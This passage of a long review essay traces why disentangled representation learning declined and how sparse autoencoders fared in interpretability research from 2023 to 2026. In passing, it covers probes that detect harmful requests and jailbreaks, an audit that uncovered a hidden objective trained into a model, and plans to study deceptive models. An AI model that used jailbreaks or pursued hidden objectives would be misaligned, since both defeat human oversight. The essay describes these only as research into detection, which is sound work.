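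A smaller group of researchers kept the original goal. In 2023 Hsu and co-authors proposed latent quantization, which restricts each latent to a small set of values, and in 2024 they combined it with two other inductive biases in a method called Tripod. A 2025 NeurIPS paper proposed a modular compositional bias. These researchers stated their inductive biases openly, which few had done before 2019. The critique seems to have changed how researchers justified new unsupervised methods, but they continued to propose them.

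### Why the leading groups left

There are five main explanations for the decline, and they predict different dates and different departures.

| Explanation | When people should leave | Who should leave first |
|---|---|---|
| The impossibility theorem | Soon after November 2018 | Designers of unsupervised methods |
| Weak results on downstream tasks | From about 2020 | People who wanted better transfer |
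| Toy benchmarks | When they try realistic images | People interested in complex scenes |
| Contrastive learning and large pretrained models | From about 2020, and faster after 2022 | People who wanted good features, and newcomers |
| Absorption into successor fields | Gradually | Nobody, since the same people continue under another name |

As an explanation, the theorem fits the dates well. Within about a year and a half of the preprint, researchers had published methods that use a few labels, pairs of images or an auxiliary variable. IEEE credits the critique with having "redirected much of the field toward weak supervision". Researchers still give the theorem as a reason for using weak supervision. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026), for example, cites it before adding weak supervision to Slot Attention.

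But a similar theorem had been in print since 1999, and researchers had still built β-VAE and its successors. The newer part of the critique was the experiment, which showed that a user without labels had no good way to tell a successful training run from a failed one. This mattered even to people who already believed that VAEs had a helpful inductive bias. The paper also won a best paper award at ICML, so it reached many people who had never read about nonlinear ICA.

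Locatello's thesis supports this reading. He recalls that after the award it was still unclear how much supervision the methods need and whether disentangled representations are worth learning at all. He thought the studies of fairness and visual reasoning showed convincingly that such representations were useful, "but we still had no method to reliably learn them" without the true factors. That problem led him to work on learning from pairs of images. He had co-written both studies, so he was not a neutral judge of them, but his account is good evidence of his own motives.

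The timing also counts against weak downstream results as a reason for the early departures, since the most discouraging tests appeared in 2021 and 2022, when the move to other fields was well under way. Those tests may explain why few researchers returned after pairs of images had made highly disentangled models possible. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), for instance, traced failures on new combinations of factors to the encoder, which put the unfamiliar images in the wrong region of the latent space. Where models succeeded, the test had withheld either too few combinations from training or only combinations of shape with some other property. A researcher who cared about generalisation could reasonably conclude that separating the latents better would not fix these failures.

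The limits of toy benchmarks explain the move to objects better than the move to causality. The MONet team wanted to get beyond scenes with one main object, but researchers in causal representation learning went on testing most of their methods on synthetic data. Reviewers did not insist on realistic images either. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer praised a new unsupervised method for convincing results on two datasets, dSprites and Shapes3D. The method trains β-TCVAE models to find a few factors at a time, removes those factors from the data and repeats the process, using UDR to help choose among runs. It was a direct attempt to fix the unreliability that the critique had exposed, and it was tested on the same kind of data.

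### Why newcomers went elsewhere

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image and different representations to different images. It produces useful features from ordinary photographs without requiring any single number in the representation to have a meaning. A student in 2021 who wanted features for other tasks could therefore use contrastive learning instead of disentanglement.

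Conference keywords show that interest was shifting quickly. According to *ICLR 2023 Paper submission analysis*, between the 2022 and 2023 conferences contrastive learning rose from tenth to eighth among keywords, diffusion models from 173rd to 14th, and large language models from 208th to 32nd. González-Márquez and Kobak found that from 2017 to 2024, VAEs and generative adversarial networks became less popular as diffusion models became more popular.

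*Trends and fads in machine learning* reports that generative adversarial networks were already declining at ICLR by 2020, although no one had published a critique of them like Locatello and colleagues' 2019 critique of disentanglement. Disentanglement researchers mostly used VAEs, and sometimes adversarial networks, so their field would probably have lost share even without that critique.

However, competition cannot explain why the first researchers left. Diffusion models and large language models became common at ICLR only after they had left, and most of the leading disentanglement researchers moved to fields where they could still look for separate, meaningful variables, rather than to contrastive learning.

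For that reason, some of the apparent decline is a change of name. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) treats disentangled representations as the special case in which no factor affects any other. *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (2023) combines both successor fields and still describes its approach as disentanglement. Neither title contains "disentangl", so the counting rule above would miss both papers, though it would include the one on batch normalisation. If many authors left the word out of their titles, a title search would show a decline even if the amount of similar research had not changed.

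The absorption of disentanglement work into other areas does not explain why researchers wanted to move. It was also incomplete, because although researchers still tried to find meaningful variables, many gave up on finding them in unlabelled data alone.

The researchers who left in 2019 and 2020 therefore probably did so mainly because of the critique's experiment and, in the DeepMind group's case, an interest in richer scenes. Any later loss of share probably had more to do with pretrained models and changing fashion. The evidence about the departures is better because those researchers wrote down some of their reasons. Nobody has measured the later loss or asked newcomers why they chose other topics.

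### Progressive or degenerating?

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a line of research that continues after its predictions fail. He thought that scientists work within research programmes, series of theories that share a core assumption. When a prediction fails, they usually keep the core and change one of the assumptions around it, which Lakatos did not consider irrational in itself. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, as when astronomers used Newton's theory to predict the return of Halley's comet. It is degenerating if the changes only explain failures after they have happened.

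In 2012, Bengio and colleagues set out the core idea of disentanglement research, that a few factors generate the data and a representation that separates them will work better for later tasks. There is a strong case that this research had begun to degenerate by 2018. Researchers responded to the faults of one penalty by proposing another, often with a new metric on which it did well. When a benefit failed to appear, they could reply that the models were not disentangled enough. But the hoped-for improvements in transfer and in handling new combinations of factors mostly failed to appear even in later tests that included highly disentangled models.

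Defenders can point to predictions that were confirmed after the critique. Rolínek and colleagues' explanation of why VAEs succeed also implied when they would fail, and Zietlow and colleagues confirmed this using altered images. The theory of paired images implied that models trained on pairs could recover the factors, and on Shapes3D they came close. Both results taught researchers something new about when learning would succeed, rather than just defending an old claim against contrary evidence.

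The core of the programme contains two claims, that a learner can find the factors and that finding them helps. The confirmed predictions concern the first claim, and the disappointments mostly concern the second. The programme became progressive on the first once researchers stated their assumptions, although later tests on real measurements, such as those from the light tunnel, have been discouraging. On the second it looks closer to degenerating, despite modest benefits for fairness and for simple predictors. Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, but for this one to recover, someone would have to find an important task on which a strong predictor does much better with disentangled representations than with entangled ones that carry the same information.

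## Sparse autoencoders from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 interpretability researchers began a new search for meaningful variables, inside trained language models. They had first tried to describe single neurons. For example, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, as Shu and colleagues recount. But some neurons were hard to describe because they had several unrelated meanings. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

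### From small models to GPT-4

In late 2023, Cunningham et al. and, at Anthropic, Bricken et al. each trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on small language models. The latents they found included some for DNA sequences and legal terms (Korznikov, Galichin et al., *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI applied sparse autoencoders to their large models Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Anthropic found a latent for sycophantic praise, and OpenAI found one that responded to remarks about human flaws. Anthropic also briefly released a version of Claude with the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. The interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso recalls in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that it talked about the bridge constantly. This was evidence that a latent could affect a model's output as well as respond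 to its input.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so outsiders could study SAEs without training their own. Several of the most important later tests used it.

Researchers also kept changing the design. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, list eight versions published between October 2023 and December 2024. Some of them corrected a fault in the original objective, whose penalty on the size of the latents makes them too small. Suppose an activation equals $a$ times one dictionary direction of length one. If the SAE gives that latent the value $c$, the loss is

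$$(a - c)^2 + \alpha c,$$

which is smallest at $c = a - \alpha/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the latent settles at 0.9 and the reconstruction is 10 per cent too weak. The Gated SAE applies the penalty only to the part of the encoder that decides whether a latent is active. The TopK SAE avoids the problem by having no penalty.

### How researchers scored them

Without known features to check against, researchers used scores that did not need them. The most common compared reconstruction with sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues measure reconstruction by explained variance,

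$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Sparsity is the average number of active latents, usually called L0. An SAE that can use more latents at once reconstructs better, so researchers counted a new design as an improvement if it reconstructed better at the same L0.

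Another score used language models to judge whether the latents made sense. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description. A second copy gets the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy in predicting which ones do.

Averaging these scores over all latents can mislead. Suppose 90 of an SAE's 100 latents are easy to describe but are each active on only 1 per cent of words, while the other ten have no clear meaning and are each active on half of all words. The average score will be high, yet a typical word activates about one clear latent and five unclear ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, noticed this problem and tried weighting each latent by how often it is active.

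SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) added tests of possible uses of the latents. Sparse probing measures how well one latent or a few can classify texts, for example by news topic or programming language. Another test measures whether a researcher can change one fact without disturbing others. The researcher copies the values of selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language spoken there. These tests are closer to real uses than reconstruction is, but a good score doesn't show that an SAE works better than a simpler method.

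### Probing

Kantamneni and colleagues made that comparison for probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a network's activations. If an SAE's latents match the model's concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns than one that uses the raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

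"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested whether adding SAEs helps someone who already has good methods. The researchers trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, chose the one that did best on validation data, and measured its performance on test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

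SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent seemed to detect the phrase "living room". It scored 0.99 on English sentences (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only 0.64 on their French translations. It was not active on the French phrase at all. Anyone who read only its description, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to work in French too.

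Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones. Their probes used each latent's highest value over the whole text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last word or word fragment. When Kantamneni's team also used the whole text, on 60 of the tasks, SAE probes won 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent. When they let the ordinary probes use the whole text too, through a learned weighted average, SAE probes won 8.7 per cent of the time. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

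A more favourable result came from a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a single latent often disagreed with the labels and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression exposed the same errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because it had not been trained on the faulty labels.

The study also casts doubt on the scores researchers had used to guide SAE design. Newer SAEs reconstructed activations better but performed only slightly better in probing, and the difference was not statistically significant. The team acknowledged that probing is an imperfect test, since even the true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

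### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations as it generates text to give the output a chosen property. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two layers of each of two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts per layer from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a model could not score well by only repeating the concept.

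The table shows average scores for steering and for detecting whether a text contains the concept. Detection scores run from 0 to 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (retraining a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
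| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The SAEs did worse than subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The detection scores suggest that inaccurate descriptions of the latents are much of the reason. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples instead of descriptions to choose the latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a suitable latent with the wrong description. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, which makes the SAE result less impressive.

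Better selection did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was wider for linear probes, which scored among the best at detection and among the worst at steering. Evidently, a direction can respond to a concept without making the model write about it. AxBench is therefore evidence against most methods that steer with a single direction, including SAEs.

### DeepMind changes course

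In March 2025 Smith and colleagues published results on using probes to detect harmful requests. Their training data mixed harmful and harmless requests and included some jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get round a model's refusals. Their second test set included jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

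A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar requests, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the new jailbreaks, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information needed for the task.

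Smith and colleagues offered two explanations. The SAE may have failed to learn a concept that the model has, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. In the second case, the SAE worked as intended and the probe combined many smaller concepts. Either way, the SAE was the wrong tool for this task. SAEs did help clean the data by revealing that formatting details, such as a closing bracket, distinguished the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

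The team lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs because they thought that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They based this view on their own results, which would not have persuaded them alone, and on the negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The few clear successes they knew of were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text).

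These negative results were not entirely independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the study of 113 tasks. But both researchers had helped to develop SAEs, and Garriga-Alonso credits Nanda with much of the method's popularity, so they had little reason to want it to fail. Garriga-Alonso also writes that DeepMind stopped working on SAEs, which overstates the decision, since Smith and colleagues said they would keep SAEs as a tool and might return to the research.

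### Random networks and random directions

These tests showed that other methods often did better, but they did not establish whether the usual scores meant anything. In 2025, Heap and colleagues tested the scores on SAEs trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. According to Garriga-Alonso, the latents seemed as easy to describe as those from trained models. A likely reason is that a random network still gives different words different activations, so a latent can respond to one kind of word and get a sensible description without reflecting anything the network learned.

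Garriga-Alonso takes the result mainly as evidence that automated descriptions are still poor. That seems fair, but it also weakens much of the earlier evidence for SAEs, which often consisted of such descriptions.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each data point by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, which nobody could know for a real model.

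In the easier version, where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none. BatchTopK had latents close to only three of the 3,200 true directions. With so many directions in so few dimensions, an SAE can combine the wrong directions and still produce a fair approximation.

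The more realistic version had common and rare features, with frequencies from about one data point in 16 to one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common. The low figures overstate the failure, because the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activations under this distribution. But someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour would care most about the features that the SAEs missed.

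The same team then trained SAEs on real activations while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. They froze the dictionary directions in one version and the encoder's directions in another. In a third, the dictionary directions could move, but not far from where they started.

The third version came very close to an ordinary SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, it explained 79 per cent of the variance compared with 85, scored 0.88 on automated descriptions compared with 0.90, and did as well or better at editing facts. However, this version could have learned a great deal, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. In the model's 2,304-dimensional activations, two random directions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so a turn of that size towards a real feature is a large change.

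The fully frozen versions are a stricter test. They explained less of the variance than an ordinary SAE (only about 60 per cent) and scored lower at editing facts (about 0.6, compared with more than 0.7). On sparse probing, however, an SAE with random dictionary directions matched the ordinary one, at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. A good sparse-probing score therefore cannot establish that an SAE has learned real features. The results don't rule out that SAEs learn some real features, and the team describes the work as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of SAEs in general.

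### Replies on steering

Two groups argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that most latents either respond to a concept in the text or affect the model's output, and that few do both. The published descriptions of latents are based on the texts that activate them, so they are a poor guide to steering. When the team kept only latents that scored well for their effect on output, SAEs scored highest among activation-altering methods at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and reached 90.7 per cent of the best method's score at another.

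Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) also replaced the descriptions. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag. For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches that also passed a threshold for effect on output. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting was still better.

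Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some latents steer well and that good labels help to find them, but its comparison with LoRA is uneven. AxBench tested every method on the same concepts, chosen in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts that their SAEs matched best, but took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. The selection also needs labelled data, which removes one of the attractions of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents a kind of controlled damage to the model, more useful in research than in products.

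### Finding what nobody has named

Peng and colleagues defended SAEs more broadly in *Position*. They accepted that SAEs may be worse at acting on known concepts, but argued that they are especially good at finding unknown ones. In probing and steering, the user names the concept beforehand and can collect examples of it. A medical researcher who wants to know what in patients' notes predicts an illness has no concept to name beforehand. An SAE can supply thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can check which ones predict the illness. Peng and colleagues also suggested using SAEs to look for unknown sources of bias in a model's output.

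This distinction explains why the negative results don't settle whether SAEs are useful. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised methods in AxBench require the concept to be specified in advance. But SAEs also need to beat alternatives at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished human from AI-written text mainly by responding to punctuation, which led them to a flaw in the dataset: the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They found the same flaw with an ordinary classifier by looking at the words it responded to most strongly. They still thought SAEs might have one advantage, because SAEs can separate several patterns, while a single classifier finds only the strongest mixture of them.

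Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used an SAE in the way Peng and colleagues recommend. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, they trained one SAE on activations from a small language model before, during and after it learned to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning. They did not say beforehand what they expected to change. Only about ten latents changed substantially, and those that became more active mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, line breaks and other formatting.

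Du and colleagues then added the strengthened directions to the original model. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the trained model. Random directions did not have the same effect. When the graders ignored format, accuracy changed much less, so most of the early gain came from presenting answers in a form the graders accepted. Longer training modestly improved reasoning. Du and colleagues used the SAE to find a possible explanation, and supported it with an experiment that did not depend on anyone's description of a latent.

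### Circuits and audits

Researchers also use SAEs to trace how a model arrives at an answer. They look for a circuit, a set of latents in different layers that influence one another and together produce the output. An imperfect SAE would normally make this unreliable, because its reconstruction leaves out part of each activation. Samuel Marks and colleagues added the missing part back as a separate term, called an error node, so that the activations add up exactly. If the error node strongly affects an answer, researchers know that the latents have missed something important.

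Garriga-Alonso cites Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* as the main use of this approach. The study used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of the network from its input instead of reconstructing the same activation. The error node shows where a circuit is incomplete but does not explain what is missing, and Garriga-Alonso writes that SAEs still explain only about 80 per cent of the variance.

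The evidence from audits is mixed. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers reported an exercise where teams looked for a hidden objective that the organisers had trained into a model. SAEs helped to find it, but searching by meaning rather than by exact words also worked well. Smith and colleagues listed audits among the promising uses of SAEs, along with investigating strange, unexplained behaviour. In such cases a tool that suggests where to look may be useful even if it is often wrong, provided that someone checks each suggestion.

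Garriga-Alonso's own defence of SAEs depends more on what they might become. He says that they did not help in his research and that many latents have no clear meaning. But he calls them the best attempt so far at breaking a model's activations into concepts, which he thinks is necessary for fully understanding a model. He regards the loss of interest in SAEs as an overcorrection. His proposals include letting an SAE use the preceding words to choose its latents, and replacing the assumption that models store concepts as directions. This is a good argument for continuing to look for a model's concepts but a weaker defence of SAEs, since a method that doesn't assume concepts are directions might have little in common with them.

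### The field in late 2026

No published count of SAE papers seems to cover 2026, so it is unclear whether the number is still rising, but new papers continue to appear. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), from August, reports that choosing latents by their statistical scores alone is not the best way to steer, partly because an SAE may split one concept among several latents. The work on reinforcement learning followed in September, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) appeared in October.

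Jørgensen and Hansen write that optimism about SAEs has faded, while Du and colleagues call them and related methods central to their field. Both claims can be true if fewer people expect SAEs to explain a whole model and more people use them as one tool among several.

It is clearer what research the main laboratories took up in 2025 than which methods they rely on now. Smith and colleagues planned to compare models with one another, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. They also recommended linear probes, which require little computation, for monitoring models for unsafe behaviour. Lee Sharkey's group gave up SAEs because of doubts about how networks represent concepts, and began to decompose a network's weights, which determine what it does, instead of its activations.

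Some of this work still depends on methods like SAEs. DeepMind's team had planned to compare versions of a model, and the study of reinforcement learning did so with an SAE. Transcoders and crosscoders also learn sparse dictionaries. Crosscoders are SAEs trained on several models at once to find the concepts they share. Smith and colleagues did not expect either method to bring a major advance soon, and Korznikov and colleagues have not yet run their frozen tests on either. Probes and weight decomposition depart further from SAEs, but a probe can find only a concept that someone has already thought to label.

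## Which lessons carry over to sparse autoencoders

In 2023, before SAEs became popular, some AI safety researchers complained that colleagues who studied superposition were working on entanglement under a new name. Machine-learning researchers had written about entangled representations since 2012, and a 2016 paper on word meanings had used the terms "polysemous" and "superposition" for a similar idea. Yet the best-known interpretability papers on neurons with several unrelated meanings, from 2017 and 2020, hardly discussed this literature. The critics acknowledged that Elhage and colleagues discussed it much more thoroughly in 2022. They mainly worried that a separate vocabulary would cut newcomers off from existing results.

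Others replied that two groups often work on the same idea under different names, and that their slightly different views of it can be useful. They thought the critics would need to find an older paper with the same arguments and very similar experiments to show repetition. Another reply was that nobody absorbs all the existing literature, so restating an old idea can make it easier to use. The critics answered that restating can also do harm, and that in this case it had mostly caused confusion.

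The defenders have the better case on originality. Elhage and colleagues showed under what conditions a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Disentanglement researchers were unlikely to find this, because their models usually had more latents than the data had factors. But the critics were right that isolation has drawbacks. Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 why researchers should train with many random seeds, yet in 2025 Song, Muhamed and colleagues still described the instability of SAE features as "often under-reported".

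### Two tests with known answers

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, aimed to do for SAEs what the 2019 critique had done for VAEs. They trained small language models on three artificial languages whose rules they knew: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. They then trained SAEs with different widths, sparsity methods and ways of rescaling the data. To score an SAE, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how often the model still produced valid strings, compared with more than 99 per cent of the time without an SAE.

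On arithmetic expressions, TopK SAEs averaged 99.88 per cent without rescaling and 0.0 per cent with both inputs and reconstructions rescaled. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty never averaged above 34 per cent on arithmetic or 2 per cent on English. These averages cover several widths and sparsity levels, so some SAEs may have done well even where the average was middling, but an average of zero means that every SAE with that rescaling failed.

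Some latents had clear meanings. One was active only on adjectives, and another only when the string needed exactly one more expression to be complete. If the model used the second latent to decide when to stop, forcing it to a high value should make the model stop too early. Menon and colleagues fixed this latent at its largest value, at zero and at minus its largest value. In their four examples, the model needed to generate 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and it generated that many each time. Fixing the adjective latent at various values had no visible effect either.

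An experiment on a two-layer model shows that a latent can have a clear meaning and still have no effect when someone changes it. The network may have stored the same information elsewhere, and two-layer models are a poor guide to large ones. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, did affect Claude's output.

Menon and colleagues then used a remedy from disentanglement research, weak supervision with pairs. They paired similar tokens (words or symbols) from the same string, much as earlier researchers had paired video frames. They also added a loss term that rewarded the SAE if blending two tokens' latents blended the model's predictions in the same proportion. The latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs now changed the output as expected, although the text quickly became ungrammatical as the effect grew.

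The remedy produced no such latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, or in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues think this is because the new term favours latents with a roughly linear effect on the output. In their grammar, the word after an adjective is always a noun, but what comes after a noun depends on the noun's role in the sentence. To work out that role, the network needs attention, which draws on other words and is highly nonlinear. The remedy therefore has its own inductive bias.

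Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, asked whether concepts represented by separate latents can also be controlled separately. They generated 382,884 English sentences from a grammar and labelled each one for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could set the correlation between two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science. They trained several kinds of SAE on language-model activations for these sentences and scored them with an extended version of DCI.

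Most latents responded to only one concept, so the SAEs had high disentanglement scores. But each concept was spread over many latents, and the gains from adding latents to a classifier did not shrink until it had at least ten. Probes trained on labels identified the concepts much better. Most methods, including the probes, did worse once the correlation between two concepts passed 0.5.

The team then increased the most influential latent for each concept. This strengthened the intended concept but also changed many unrelated ones. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target by the total change in the other concepts. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve conditions, so the other concepts combined typically changed three or four times as much as the target, though no single one changed that much. The main test set each latent to five times its highest value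 in the training data, and a smaller increase might have fewer side effects.

When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The latents did not interfere with each other, but each still affected several concepts. A disentanglement score alone is therefore weak evidence of whether someone can change one concept without changing others.

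### Where the comparison breaks down

The 2019 theorem does not apply directly to SAEs, because it allows any reversible mixture of the factors, while an SAE's decoder can only add up directions. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each standing for one feature, and only one feature is active at a time. Every activation then lies on one of the two axes. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees can reproduce the point (1, 0), but only by combining 0.71 of one direction with −0.71 of the other. An SAE limited to one active latent at a time therefore can't reproduce that point with the rotated dictionary.

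Song and colleagues state a general version of this result. A code is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its latents are active. A dictionary $A$ satisfies the spark condition if, for any two $k$-sparse codes $f$ and $f'$,

$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f',$$

so no activation has two different sparse explanations. Suppose two such dictionaries both reproduce the same data exactly with $k$-sparse codes. If the data are varied enough, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their directions. For a dictionary with $d$ directions, a suitable set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples is enough.

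With 16 directions and 3 active at a time, this formula gives 940,800 examples. In a simulation of that size with only 50,000 examples, TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 out of 1 to the true directions, while SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty reached 0.63. With 16,384 directions and 64 active, an ordinary size for a research SAE, the formula gives a number with more than 360 digits. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

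The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, and the argument for TopK SAEs assumes an encoder that finds the correct sparse code. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, explain why the encoder is a weak point. In compressed sensing theory, $M$ numbers are very likely enough to recover $K$ active features out of $N$ if $M$ exceeds a constant times $K\log(N/K)$. For 64 active features out of 16,384, that is about 355 times the constant, so the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma 2 2B activation may contain enough information. But finding the sparse code is a hard search problem, and an SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear step. Klindt and colleagues report a proof that such an encoder cannot achieve the best possible recovery, and suggest that this may be why SAEs trained on the same data differ.

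SAE researchers can also test their latents by editing a trained language model's activations and seeing what changes, because the model already uses those activations to choose the next word. Most disentanglement researchers had no such test, and photographs can't show whether a VAE has split colour into the right factors. Mueller and colleagues similarly distinguish between learning a representation from scratch and simplifying an already trained network. An edit can show that a direction matters to the network, but other directions may describe the same computation equally well.

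### Stating the assumptions

Once disentanglement researchers stated their assumptions, as those who worked on pairs of images did, they could say what data a method needed.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out what several SAE designs assume, and compared their argument with the 2019 critique. A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers passes a threshold, so the activations it responds to all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If a model stores small, medium and large as increasing distances along one direction, a ReLU latent can respond to large alone, or to medium and large together, but not to medium alone. A TopK SAE is more flexible in this respect, but it uses the same number of latents for every input. This is a poor fit for a model in which some concepts take up one dimension and others take up more, as the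 days of the week do when a model arranges them in a circle.

Stated assumptions can also lead to predictions. Mueller and colleagues tested the sparse shift autoencoder, whose theory implies it should separate two concepts unless they are perfectly correlated. Its scores held steady up to that point, and it did best among the unsupervised methods. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid the limits they found in ReLU and TopK SAEs. It did less well in the same test, although it handled moderate correlations.

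Nobody can yet check these assumptions fully for a large language model, and Hindupur and colleagues admit that the true arrangement of its concepts is still unknown. A method can also fail when its assumptions hold, as happened in the light tunnel. But researchers who state their assumptions at least know where to look after a failure. Menon and colleagues, for example, could explain why their remedy worked for adjectives but not for nouns. The lesson that researchers should state their assumptions carries over to SAEs with little change.

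### Reporting what changes with the seed

The 2019 critique measured how much VAEs depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran a related test on SAEs, training pairs on the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They matched each latent in one SAE with its best counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart.

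An SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of them between training runs, compared with 42 per cent for an SAE with about 33,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even in a comparison of nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Wider SAEs had a smaller proportion of latents in common, and longer training increased that proportion. Some unshared latents were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run can miss features that people would find meaningful.

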